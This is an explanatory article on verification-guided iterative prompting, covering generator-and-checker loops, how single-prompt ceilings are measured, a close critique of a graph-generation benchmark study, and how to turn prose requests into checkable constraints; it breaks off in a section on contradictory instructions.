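# Verification-guided iterative prompting: generating, checking and revising language model output against explicit constraints

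## How the loop works and what a single-prompt ceiling is

Verification-guided iterative prompting is a method for getting a language model to produce text, code or data that meets stated requirements. A language model is a program that produces text in response to a written request, called a prompt. The model writes a draft, and a separate check compares it with the requirements. If something fails, the next prompt specifies what to fix. This loop repeats until a draft passes or the budget runs out. The model does not change, so the method also works with commercial models that outsiders can only query. Researchers have applied it to computer programs, mathematics problems, slide layouts and the extraction of facts from prose, and some report that the loop scores higher than any single prompt they tried. The strength of that evidence depends on what the check can detect and which prompts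 they tried.

### The parts of the loop

A loop starts from a request, such as "a connected 3-regular graph with 8 nodes". Whoever builds the loop breaks the request into constraints, each a single stated requirement that a draft either meets or fails. "At most 200 words" is therefore a better constraint than "well organised". The language model that writes the drafts, called the generator, receives the request and returns a first draft.

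The checker, which many papers call a verifier, decides whether that draft meets the constraints. It can be a program, a second model, or the generator itself answering a different prompt. It returns a violation report, a list of the failed constraints in as much detail as the builder chooses. A few lines of ordinary code paste the report into a revised prompt, normally next to the request and the failed draft, and the generator writes again. One pass of checking and revising is called a round.

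In symbols, let G be the generator, x the request, C the set of constraints and T the maximum number of rounds:

- y₀ = G(x)
- Vₜ = the constraints in C that draft yₜ fails
- if Vₜ is empty, or t = T, stop
- otherwise yₜ₊₁ = G(x, yₜ, Vₜ), and check again

### An example by hand

A graph here is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. The number of edges at a node is its degree. "3-regular" means that every node has degree 3, and "connected" means that a path leads from any node to any other. The request also implies that the graph has exactly 12 edges, because eight nodes with three edge-ends each make 24 edge-ends, and every edge has two ends. A checker can test implied constraints like this one alongside the explicit ones, as *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does in its benchmark of graph generation.

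Suppose the generator answers with a ring and four lines across it:

- ring: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–7, 7–8, 8–1
- across: 1–5, 2–6, 3–7, 4–7

| Constraint | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 8 nodes | met | met |
| no repeated edge, no edge from a node to itself | met | met |
| 12 edges (implied) | met | met |
| connected | met | met |
| every node has degree 3 | failed | met |

The violation report lists two errors: node 7 has degree 4 instead of 3, and node 8 has degree 2 instead of 3. With this report in the prompt, the generator replaces the edge 4–7 with 4–8. The second check finds no violations, so the loop stops after one revision. Checking only the edge count would have missed both errors, because the surplus at node 7 cancels the shortfall at node 8.

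### What a checker can get wrong

A checker can pass a wrong draft (false acceptance) or fail a correct one (false rejection). For example, if the task is to construct a connected 3-regular graph on eight nodes, a draft might consist of two separate clusters of four nodes, each with all six possible edges inside it. This graph has 8 nodes, 12 edges and degree 3 everywhere, but it is wrong because no path links the clusters. A checker without a connectedness test accepts it. False rejection can occur because the task has five different correct answers, not counting relabellings, so a checker that compares each draft with one stored answer rejects the other four.

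A sound checker never accepts a draft that breaks the stated constraints. A program that counts edges and degrees correctly is sound for those constraints, but it will still accept the two disconnected clusters if nobody listed connectedness as a constraint. Soundness also doesn't limit false rejections, since a checker that rejected every draft would be sound. Precision, the share of accepted drafts that are correct, is often a more useful measure than soundness for someone who has to use the output.

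An executable checker is a program, such as a solver, a proof checker or a unit test (a short piece of code that runs another piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one). A model judge is a language model used as a checker. It can check constraints that nobody knows how to program, such as politeness, but its mistakes are harder to predict and may occur on the same cases as the generator's. Executable checkers can also miss faults. Li and Shi (2026) make this point in *Interaction Scaling* under the name of coverage: a linter, which inspects source code without running it, cannot detect a bug that appears only at run time.

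Some checkers fall between the two kinds. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a language model write unit tests for its own programs and then ran those tests. Running the tests gave exact results, but the tests themselves were the model's guess at what the programs should do. Among solutions that passed the tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, another standard set. Of the MBPP solutions that failed the tests, 59% were correct. The loop raised the HumanEval score from 80.1% to 91.0%, but on MBPP it reached only 77.1%, below the 80.1% of a single GPT-4 call. Shinn and colleagues attributed the shortfall to false acceptances, which end the loop with a wrong answer. After a false rejection, the model may still identify the faulty test and leave its program unchanged.

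### Four loops from 2023

The method took shape within a few months. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model wrote a draft, answered a second prompt asking for specific, actionable feedback on it, and revised it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, including dialogue, code and acronyms, which encouraged the belief that a model can usefully criticise an answer it could not get right the first time. In mathematics, however, gains never exceeded 0.2 points, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Shinn and colleagues, publishing in the same month, added a written memory of earlier failures and used a different checker for each kind of task. The checkers included tests the model wrote itself, a model judge, a hand-written rule that flagged an agent stuck in repetition or past 30 actions,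 and, for question answering, an exact comparison with the known answer. Real users don't have that last checker, because anyone who already knew the answer wouldn't need the loop.

By May 2023, researchers had begun to shift towards outside checks. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, let the generator consult Google search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for mathematics and a toxicity-scoring service for offensive text. On question answering, this raised F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, by 5.6 points for one OpenAI model and 7.7 for another; when the models had only their own critiques, the changes were −0.03 and +2.33. Han, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *PiVe*, trained a small separate model to check lists of facts that the generator had extracted from sentences. They deleted facts from correct lists and taught the small model to name the missing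 one, or to output "Correct"; the named facts were added to the generator's next prompt. Three rounds raised the match with the reference facts from 13.5 to 20.2 on one dataset, though this training did not teach the checker to spot facts that the generator had made up. In October, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that self-critique without outside feedback lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and the early belief in self-correction lost much of its support. The current view is more measured. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, treat such failures as specific to particular models, prompts and tasks, rather than as a general inability.

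### The single-prompt ceiling

Han and colleagues justified their loop by observing that GPT-3.5's output still contained errors however many worked examples they put in the prompt and whichever prompting style they chose. Later work turned that kind of observation into a number. The single-prompt ceiling is the best score a given model reaches on a task with one call, over a stated set of prompts. For a model M, a task D and a set of prompts P,

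ceiling(M, D, P) = the maximum, over prompts p in P, of M's average score on D with one call using p.

The score is an average because a model's output varies from call to call, and picking the best-scoring of many calls would already be a form of selection.

All three arguments of the formula matter. The model matters because training changes the ceiling. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers can train a model on the results of its own searches and revisions, so that it produces answers in a single pass that once took a long search. The task matters just as much. In the experiments of Madaan and colleagues, one call to GPT-4 scored 92.9 on school mathematics and 15.0 on writing a sentence that had to contain up to 30 given concepts, so a loop had almost no room to improve the mathematics score and a great deal of room to improve the other.

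Comparisons between a loop and a single-prompt ceiling most easily go wrong in the choice of prompts used to measure the ceiling, and the same sentence-writing task became the standard example. Madaan and colleagues had reported that their loop raised ChatGPT's coverage of the required concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt, the only one used to measure the ceiling, did not clearly say that all the concepts had to appear, while the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. They reran the experiment on a later version of the model and got 53.0% for the first prompt and 61.1% for the loop. When they added a plain instruction to include all the concepts, a single call scored 81.8%, and adding the loop lowered the score to 75.1%.

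Adding prompts to P can raise the ceiling but never lower it, so any published ceiling is a lower bound on what the best possible wording would achieve. Wei and colleagues calculate their ceiling by taking the best of four prompting styles separately for each of six classes of task, which differ in their type of constraint. They explicitly make no claim about prompts outside those four styles.

### Three ways to score above it

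Checked resampling draws fresh drafts from the same prompt until the checker accepts one, so it selects drafts without revising them. Suppose the best prompt yields a correct draft 40% of the time. With an error-free checker and up to five independent drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. This figure holds only if every request is equally hard. If the model always succeeds on 40% of the requests and never on the rest, five drafts still give 40%. This is what Cai and colleagues mean when they warn that more sampling can leave a shared systematic error untouched. Loops that revise also select. Li and Shi's loop returns the best-scoring draft of the whole run, so by its own scoring the result cannot be worse than the first draft, even if every revision did harm.

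The feedback may also carry information that the first prompt lacked. A search result can contain a fact absent from both the prompt and the model's training, and a failing test can show how a program actually handles an awkward input. Li and Shi's central argument is that longer reasoning and repeated sampling draw on the same fixed model and prompt, so neither can add new information, while an outside measurement can. They concede that the underlying theorem limits the flow of information, not the quality a model can reach, so the effect on quality has to be tested by experiment. The rerun by Huang and colleagues shows a much simpler version of the same effect, in which the "new" information was an instruction that belonged in the first prompt.

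Each round also adds computation through another model call and more generated text, and models often do better when they generate more before settling on an answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends longer or repeated reasoning where a solution can improve step by step, and sampling where complete answers are easy to compare. Added computation is not always easy to distinguish from added information. In the eight-node example, the checker reported that node 7 has degree 4, which the generator could have worked out from its own draft by counting. The checker contributed a reliable count, which is closer to computation than to new information about the world.

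### When one call already contains a loop

The definition of the ceiling assumes that one call means one attempt, which is often untrue for current models. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, commonly check and revise that working within a single call. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) traces this behavior to the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where the developers rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, and self-checking appeared without any instruction to do it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it also needed no external loop. The notation in *FoE* (2026), a study of errors in reasoning models, allows for several complete solutions in one run, separated by passages of self-doubt.

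Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found that reasoning models' internal checking rarely corrected a wrong answer. They ran eight models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked every point at which a candidate answer appeared. Over 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Training on examples with the most re-checking raised accuracy by about 4 points compared with the least, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. These results cover only mathematics and models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact shares may have changed.

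Anyone reporting a ceiling for a reasoning model therefore has to state how much reasoning the call allowed and whether the model could run code or search during it. A call with a code interpreter may already include an executable checker. Without those details, a loop around a model with short reasoning can appear to beat a ceiling that the same model would pass in one call with longer reasoning. Wei and colleagues left out models specialised for reasoning, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the ceiling they report does not extend to those models.

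## A worked case: generating graphs to a specification

The request for a connected 3-regular graph with eight nodes comes from GraphInstruct, a benchmark of 800 such instructions that Wei and colleagues built to identify the errors language models make when generating graphs. They then used its checker to drive a loop, which they report "consistently surpasses the prompt-engineering ceiling" on the three models they tried. The study is a good test of that claim because it describes the loop, the ceiling and the scores in enough detail to redo much of the arithmetic. The full method beats the four prompts they compared it with, but the loop alone achieves less than half of that margin. None of their experiments distinguishes the effect of revising a draft from that of generating new drafts until the checker accepts one.

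### The instructions and the score

Wei and colleagues wrote 40 templates by hand and varied the numbers in them to get 800 instructions, which they sorted into six levels, L0 to L5, by the kind of constraint involved. Weak models do worst at L2, where four or more constraints apply at once, so a higher level is not necessarily harder. When asked for a 3×5 grid, which has 15 nodes, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) produced 19 nodes and broke four of the seven constraints.

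| Level | Instructions | What it tests | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 100 | readable format | a graph with 3 nodes | 0.05 |
| L1 | 200 | one named property | a tree with 5 nodes | 0.10 |
| L2 | 200 | several constraints at once | a connected 3-regular graph with 8 nodes | 0.15 |
| L3 | 150 | numerical targets | 12 nodes in two communities, at most 45.1% of possible edges present | 0.20 |
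| L4 | 100 | a real-world domain | a social network of 10 users | 0.25 |
| L5 | 50 | edits to a given graph | add the fewest edges that make a four-node graph 3-regular | 0.25 |

Each instruction has a machine-readable list of its constraints, both explicit ones ("5 nodes") and implied ones (a tree with 5 nodes has 4 edges and no cycles). The checker is a program that reads this list, so it doesn't have to interpret the English. Anyone using the method on their own requests would have to write such a list first. Nine of the L2 instructions are deliberately impossible, and the data file flags them as infeasible. One requires a graph with a group of three nodes and a group of seven, edges only between the groups, and degree 5 for every node, although a node in the larger group has only three possible neighbours.

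The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and combines four measures:

- Instruction match is the degree to which the graph meets the listed constraints without contradicting them.
- Structure is mainly the share of answers that are valid graphs, plus the share that are not duplicates. At L3 and L4 it also includes closeness to a large reference collection.
- Text similarity counts only at L4, where it rewards meaningful labels and overlap with a reference solution.
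- Embedding similarity counts from L3 upwards and compares numerical summaries of the generated graphs with those of reference graphs.

Instruction match accounts for 62.5% to 86% of the weight, depending on the level, and about 69% of the final score. L4 and L5 together make up half the final score, although they contain fewer than a fifth of the instructions.

### The four prompts and the "Oracle"

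Wei and colleagues ran eleven models with four styles of prompt, five times per instruction, to measure an upper limit on performance. The zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and a fixed output format. The few-shot prompt adds three solved examples from the same level. The zero-CoT prompt adds "Let's think step by step" to the zero-shot prompt (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written-out reasoning). The few-CoT prompt gives examples with the reasoning written out.

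They call the resulting ceiling, the best style at each level, the Oracle. For GPT-4o-mini, zero-CoT was best from L0 to L3, few-shot at L4 and few-CoT at L5. Putting those scores into the weighted average gives

0.05 × 0.880 + 0.10 × 0.920 + 0.15 × 0.726 + 0.20 × 0.804 + 0.25 × 0.798 + 0.25 × 0.801 ≈ 0.805.

The best single style for this model, zero-CoT, scored 0.784 overall, so picking a style for each level added 0.021. Those picks require seeing the scores first, which makes the Oracle a stricter baseline than an ordinary user's prompt. But all four styles are generic. None restates the constraints as a checklist or explains how to calculate a property, while the loop's prompts do both.

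### The loop, step by step

Wei and colleagues call their loop VGIG, for verification-guided iterative generation. For every instruction it runs three separate chains, each of which works as follows:

1. The generator writes a first draft. Its temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 depending on the chain.
2. The checker calculates the share of constraints that the draft meets. The chain ends if the draft meets all of them, or if the data file flags the instruction as infeasible.
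3. If the program cannot read the draft as a graph at all, the generator receives the original prompt again and writes a fresh draft. Two unreadable drafts in a row end the chain.
4. If the draft is readable but breaks a constraint, the generator receives the instruction, the current draft and the violation report, and revises at a lower temperature.
5. The revision replaces the current draft only if it meets a larger share of the constraints.
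6. The chain returns to step 2, for at most T rounds.

Selection happens only within each chain, and all three final drafts go into the results. Because of step 5, a harmful revision wastes only the call. Step 3 is checked resampling with readability as the only test, which matters a great deal for a weak model. With the zero-shot prompt, 45% of GPT-4o-mini's answers at L2 were unreadable. If every attempt failed independently at that rate, one redraw would cut the share to 20% before any revision.

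The violation report can have one of three levels of detail. For the faulty eight-node draft from earlier, with degree 4 at node 7 and degree 2 at node 8, the pass/fail report indicates only that some constraint failed. The coarse report names the category of the failed constraint, here degree. The fine report gives the exact constraint and its expected and observed values. For editing tasks, the fine report also shows how far the generator got through the list of edits.

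### Choosing the first prompt

The second component, CAAP (constraint-aware adaptive prompting), selects the prompt for the first draft. The program looks up the level of the instruction and the group to which the model belongs: strong models, mid-range GPT models, mid-range open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) or weak models. Wei and colleagues derived the table from their survey, where the average effect of each style, compared with the zero-shot prompt, depended heavily on the level:

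| Level | Few-shot | Zero-CoT | Few-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | −0.016 | +0.007 | −0.025 |
| L1 | −0.024 | +0.008 | −0.016 |
| L2 | −0.034 | +0.038 | −0.018 |
| L3 | +0.003 | +0.004 | −0.048 |
| L4 | +0.069 | −0.007 | +0.049 |
| L5 | +0.003 | +0.037 | +0.045 |

At L2, for example, weak models get the step-by-step sentence and a checklist of the constraints, while strong models get examples with reasoning. At L3, weak models also get formulas for the numerical properties in the request. At L4, every model gets examples. The table separates GPT models from the others because few-CoT lowered the overall scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini by about 0.04 but raised those of all three sizes of Qwen3.5 by 0.040 to 0.052.

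The L4 average is more reliable than the L2 average. Examples helped all eleven models at L4, but at L2 they lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.585 to 0.427 and raised GPT-4.1's from 0.865 to 0.890. Wei and colleagues attribute the losses to models copying the shape of the example instead of meeting the new constraints. GPT-4o-mini also lost points because its share of unreadable answers rose from 45% to 56%.

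The table's rule against using few-CoT with weak models at L5 appears to be based on a wrong number, a drop of 0.041. In the published scores, few-CoT raised GPT-4o-mini from 0.750 to 0.801 at that level, the highest of its four scores, and GPT-3.5 from 0.752 to 0.805. Few-CoT lowered the weak models' scores by about 0.041 over all levels combined, so the overall figure may have been mistaken for the L5 one.

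The third component is a set of facts about eight domains, which Wei and colleagues compiled by hand using textbooks on networks. For a molecule, the prompt gives the maximum number of bonds for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and a typical range for the average degree. For a citation network, it includes the facts that there are no cycles and that a few papers attract many of the citations. These facts apply only at L4.

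### The results

The combined method puts all three components together. It beat the Oracle on every model tested:

| Model | Zero-shot | Oracle | Prompt table alone | Loop alone | Combined | Combined minus Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.752 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.820 | 0.855 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.822 | 0.858 | 0.863 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.809 | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.035 |

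Wei and colleagues credit the loop with most of the gain. That is fair when the gain is measured from the zero-shot score, because the loop alone achieves between two thirds and three quarters of the improvement that the loop and a better prompt achieve together. But the claim is about passing the ceiling, and the loop alone passes it by only 0.011 to 0.017, or 30% to 46% of the combined margin. The rest appears only when the loop starts from a better prompt.

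The prompt table's results are harder to reconcile with the claim. This method doesn't use the checker, yet it scores slightly above the Oracle on all three models. The Oracle was supposed to be the upper limit for prompting alone, so it must have been set too low. Including the new prompts raises that limit to at least 0.813, 0.863 and 0.876. The combined method exceeds these scores by 0.042, 0.031 and 0.032. Those margins are respectable, but they cover only five ways of prompting, and we don't know how a sixth would score.

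A second table in the same paper, which compares costs, gives different scores for some of these methods. The loop alone scores 0.810 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.863 on DeepSeek-V3. Both scores are only 0.005 above the Oracle, and under the paper's own rule a difference must exceed 0.005 to count. The prompt table alone drops to 0.800 and 0.855, just below the Oracle, while the combined method's scores stay the same. The loop's lower score on GPT-4o-mini is most likely due to the number of rounds, since in another experiment it scored 0.810 with three rounds and 0.821 with five. That would not explain why the prompt table's score also changed. Only the combined method clearly beats the Oracle in both tables.

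### What the controls leave open

The improvement might come from the extra calls rather than the checker, so Wei and colleagues ran two controls. In both, the model writes three answers. In the retry control, the program keeps the last answer, and in the self-consistency control, it returns what they describe as the majority or best one. Both controls scored within 0.01 of a single zero-shot call on all three models. They conclude that sampling without verification fails on this kind of task, and that developers should use their budget for verification rather than parallel sampling.

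The retry control could be expected to score the same as a single call, because the last of three independent answers is no better on average than the first. A majority vote also helps little when a request has many correct answers and two of them rarely match. These controls show that drawing more samples does not help if nobody checks them, but they do not test sampling and verification together. The missing control is checked resampling, in which the model writes as many fresh drafts as the loop has calls and the same checker picks the one that meets the most constraints. With four independent drafts and a 45% rate of unreadable answers, all four would be unreadable only 4% of the time. Some of the loop's gain at L2 would surely appear in that control as well, but the published results do not show how much.

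The experiment on feedback detail is the closest the study comes to an answer. Using GPT-4o-mini and three rounds, Wei and colleagues changed only the violation report:

| Setting | Quality |
|---|---|
| Retry, no checker | 0.749 |
| Pass/fail | 0.795 |
| Coarse report | 0.802 |
| Fine report | 0.810 |

Going from no checker to a pass/fail message produced 75% of the total gain (0.046 out of 0.061). The paper interprets this as evidence that the richness of the feedback matters most, which is odd because a message that some constraint failed contains almost no detail. The pass/fail setting differs from retry in that the program redraws unreadable answers, stops when a draft passes and keeps the better of two drafts, all of which are forms of selection. The generator also sees its failed draft and works at a lower temperature, so it may be doing some real revision too. *Aggregating LLM-Based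 Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), which describes a similar loop for arranging objects in a space, likens pass/fail feedback to rejection sampling, another name for checked resampling.

Still, the detail had some value. Of the three kinds of feedback, only the fine report raised the loop's score above GPT-4o-mini's Oracle score of 0.805.

### How many rounds helped

Wei and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rounds, again on GPT-4o-mini and with the fine report. The scores were:

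| Maximum rounds | Quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 0.821 |
| 7 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 0.818 |
| 15 | 0.827 |
| 20 | 0.816 |

The first round produced most of the gain, raising the score from 0.752 to 0.800. Four more rounds added 0.021, and after that the scores fluctuated without a trend. The authors put the start of the plateau at about five rounds. They treat differences of up to 0.005 as noise, but they derived that threshold from this same plateau rather than from repeated runs, and the scores on the plateau span 0.011. The evidence shows that running 20 rounds is wasteful on these tasks, but it is too weak to distinguish five rounds from seven, and it covers only one model.

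They contrast this short plateau with the 10 to 20 rounds they regard as normal for loops on ordinary text, citing *Self-Refine* among others. But *Self-Refine* stopped after at most four rounds, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest.

### Why the domain tasks stayed flat

At L4, the loop barely changed GPT-4o-mini's score. The zero-shot score was 0.744, and the score with the loop stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 across all 24 combinations of eight round limits and three kinds of feedback.

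Wei and colleagues attribute this to what the checker measures. Models already scored 0.89 to 0.93 on instruction match at this level, but text similarity, which the checker does not measure, averaged 0.05. Once a graph meets every listed constraint, the generator gets no further feedback, however little the graph looks like a real citation network. In their view, the model lacks domain knowledge, and the remedy is to supply examples or retrieve similar graphs. Three examples in the prompt did raise the score to 0.798. However, those examples came from the same pool of reference solutions used to measure text similarity, so part of the improvement may come from matching the references' format.

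Their other L4 results do not fit the explanation so well. In the prompt table, adding the domain facts to the examples gave a score of 0.801, so the facts contributed almost nothing without the loop. With the loop running too, the score rose to 0.843, so the loop can evidently help at L4 under some conditions. Text similarity cannot account for the rise, because even the highest value any model reached, 0.176, would add only about 0.02 to the score for the level. Most of the improvement must have come from better constraint satisfaction or better structure. The domain facts may have given the checker more to test, since Wei and colleagues describe them as auxiliary constraints. Running the loop with the examples but without the facts would have settled the question, but they did not do this.

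### When the checker is also the judge

The checker that guides the loop also produces the instruction-match measure, which makes up about 69% of the quality score. Any method that filters its drafts using most of the scoring formula will tend to score well, and the Oracle had no such filter. In principle, a loop could score well with graphs that pass the checker but are useless in other ways.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection and audited the combined method's output. The structure measure, which they treat as an independent check, rose along with instruction match, from 0.71 to 0.84 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.79 to 0.88 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.80 to 0.89 for Qwen3.5-35B. They also read 50 outputs and found none that was readable but degenerate.

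The manual reading is the better of the two arguments. At four of the six levels, the structure measure gives valid answers a weight of 70% and uniqueness 30%. An unreadable answer counts as invalid, and readable graphs already score close to 1 on structure, according to the paper. Since the loop regenerates unreadable answers, the measure would rise even if no graph met its specification any better.

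The overlap is not very serious for a request like the eight-node graph. The user asked for certain degrees and a connected graph, and the program tests exactly those properties, so a graph that passes meets the request. The overlap matters more for requirements that nobody wrote down. If a constraint is missing from the list, it is also missing from the feedback and most of the score, and the study's results would not reveal the omission.

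### A prompt table fitted to the test

Wei and colleagues built the prompt table from scores on the same 800 instructions they later used to test the combined method. They acknowledge this at the start of an appendix on cross-validation, which means making a choice on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Later in the appendix, they argue that only the Oracle benefits from having seen the test, because the combined method follows a fixed procedure for each instruction. However, that procedure uses the table they built from the test scores.

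Their argument depends on a cross-validation of the Oracle. They divided the instructions into five parts, chose the best style for each level on four of them, and scored those choices on the fifth. When they kept instructions with similar constraints in the same part, the Oracle's score fell by 0.039, 0.048 and 0.063 on the three models. They infer that the combined method's true lead is roughly 0.08 to 0.11, rather than 0.035 to 0.050.

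The choices do not support that inference. Six levels and five parts make 30 choices per model, and only two of them differed from the original Oracle's for each of the three models. On Qwen3.5-35B, the four styles differ by at most 0.097 at any level. If the parts are of equal size, two changed choices can therefore shift the final score by about 0.01 at most, much less than the 0.063 drop. The rest of the drop presumably comes from how the procedure divides and averages the instructions, which would affect the combined method's score just as much. With a finer division of the instructions, the change was between −0.001 and +0.006.

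Judging by the same numbers, fitting the prompt table to the test probably did little harm. If the best style for a level hardly depends on which instructions are used, a table based on all 800 should also work on new instructions written from the same templates, though it may not work on graphs of a different kind. The published margin of 0.035 to 0.050 therefore needs no correction in either direction.

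### What the loop costs

In the figures Wei and colleagues report, the loop uses almost no extra tokens. On GPT-4o-mini it used 440 tokens per valid graph, compared with 436 for a zero-shot call. The combined method used 547, about a quarter more. They explain that chains stop early when a draft passes, and that the number of calls hardly changes because their program accumulates text within a chain instead of making several round trips to the model.

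This does not fit the algorithm they describe. The checker cannot test a draft until the generator has finished it, and every revision is a new call with a new prompt. At L2, 45% of GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot answers were unreadable, and each of those triggers a second call before any other constraint is considered. With three rounds, an instruction can take up to 12 calls across the three chains. Measuring tokens per valid graph hides some of this usage, because the figure falls whenever an invalid answer becomes valid. The program may also have logged only part of the text. Until someone counts the calls, we won't know how much the loop costs or how many fresh samples the same money would have bought.

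### Stronger models and reasoning models

A developer who wants better graphs can also switch to a better model. One zero-shot call to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.859 in the survey, about the same as the 0.855 GPT-4o-mini reached with the prompt table, the domain facts and the loop. Wei and colleagues did not run the loop on Sonnet 4.6 or any other model in their top group. The margin over the Oracle was largest for the weakest of the three models, which they take to suggest that weak models have the most to gain.

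They also excluded models specialised for reasoning, but one of their results may indicate how such models would perform. In the cost table, Qwen3.5-35B ran with its built-in reasoning switched on. The retry control, which has no checker, then scored 0.874, up from 0.800 without reasoning and slightly above the Oracle's 0.872. Letting the model reason before answering therefore helped about as much as picking the best of four prompts for every level. The combined method reached 0.915, a further gain of 0.041. Retry used more than seven times as many tokens as the zero-shot baseline in that table, which suggests that the baseline ran without reasoning, so this is not a clean comparison with a ceiling for reasoning models.

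A smaller study of a similar task provides direct evidence on reasoning models. In *Are LLMs Truly Graph-Savvy?*, Demirci, Kerur and Singh (2025) asked fifteen models to generate five kinds of graph, including a delivery schedule, a quantum circuit and a road network, and used a script to check every constraint. An answer passed only if it met all of them. Averaged over three prompting methods, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini-high and o1 passed 82.7% and 78.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.3% for the two smallest Llama models.

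One of the three prompting methods gave a model that had failed a single round of feedback, using the script's error report. This raised the pass rate of the reasoning models by 16 to 28 percentage points, so even strong models still benefited from the loop. The two smallest Llama models gained less than 5 points, while the largest Llama gained about 30 and xAI's Grok-v3 gained 48. This pattern complicates the idea that the weakest models benefit most, since a model has to be good enough to act on an error report and the smallest ones apparently were not.

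Demirci and colleagues had no resampling control either, but the expected gain from resampling is limited. If a model passes a request with probability p, one fresh attempt after a failure adds (1 − p) × p to its pass rate, which is at most 25 points however hard or easy the individual requests are. A second try could explain most of the gains they report. It could not explain Grok-v3's 48-point gain unless chance played a large part, which is possible with only 25 runs per model and prompting method. The error report probably helped that model, at least.

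The third prompting method included the checking script in the first prompt, so the model could consult every test before writing. This did not consistently beat feedback, and some models did worse with it than with the plain request, so knowing the rules in advance apparently could not replace a report of which ones the draft had broken.

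## Writing the constraints and testing the checker

Outside a benchmark such as GraphInstruct, requests arrive as ordinary prose, so whoever builds the loop has to write the list of constraints, choose a way to check each item and find out how often the checks go wrong. Suppose a shop sends this request, along with a product sheet that gives the price (£45) and the colours:

> Write a 200-word notice for our website about the new Brightwell kettle. Mention the 1.7-litre capacity, the two-year guarantee and the price. Don't say that it saves energy, because we haven't tested that. Keep it friendly, and list the colours if there's room.

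### From prose to a list

*DIALEVAL* (2026), a system for judging whether models follow instructions, keeps to one requirement per constraint by having a model extract requirements that are indivisible and that a checker can verify independently. Split this way, the shop's second sentence becomes three constraints, and a violation report can show which one failed. Splitting may also make a model judge slightly more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge assessed the work of programming agents on three narrow questions: whether it met the task's requirements, whether the output had the right format and whether the logs showed errors. Accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with any one question and 78.3% with the average of all three.

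Some constraints depend on others, as in "if you mention the guarantee, link to its terms". *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies in a logical formula. The paper's system, NSVIF, checks each constraint separately, and a solver then determines whether the whole formula holds.

Each constraint also needs a definite boundary. Read literally, "a 200-word notice" rules out 199 words, which the shop surely doesn't mean, so the builder might allow 180 to 220 words, not counting the heading. Some wording has no boundary. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) discarded about 6% of the requirements in their sources as ambiguous or unverifiable while assembling a test set for model judges. For example, they rejected demands for the "most up-to-date" information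 that gave no date or source to compare it with.

A good way to find implied requirements is to consider which texts you would need to check. *From Instructions to Constraints* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes constraints on the output alone, on the output compared with the input, and on several outputs compared with each other. For the kettle, comparing the notice with the product sheet suggests that the prices must match and that the notice must not contain invented features. If the shop also wants an email about the kettle, comparing it with the notice suggests that both must state the same guarantee.

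The last step in making the list is to separate requirements from preferences. A draft that fails a requirement is revised, while preferences only help to choose between drafts that pass. The shop wants the colours "if there's room", so a notice without them is acceptable. Wang and colleagues instead combine all constraints into an average weighted by importance. That works for ranking drafts, but if the average also decided which drafts pass, a notice with a forbidden claim could still pass because it listed every colour.

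### Contradictions and impossible requests

A loop given an impossible request keeps retrying until its budget runs out. Su and colleagues warn that NSVIF could cause endless retries here because it treats every constraint as mandatory. Wei and colleagues' loop avoided this only because its data file flagged impossible requests.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictions to 100 instructions for emails, stories, plans and similar texts. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When the researchers asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3%. F1 combines precision with the share of real conflicts the model found. Conflicts between different kinds of constraint were harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 92.7% when both constraints were of the same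 kind, such as two length limits, but 74.6% when they differed in kind, such as a required phrase and a style.

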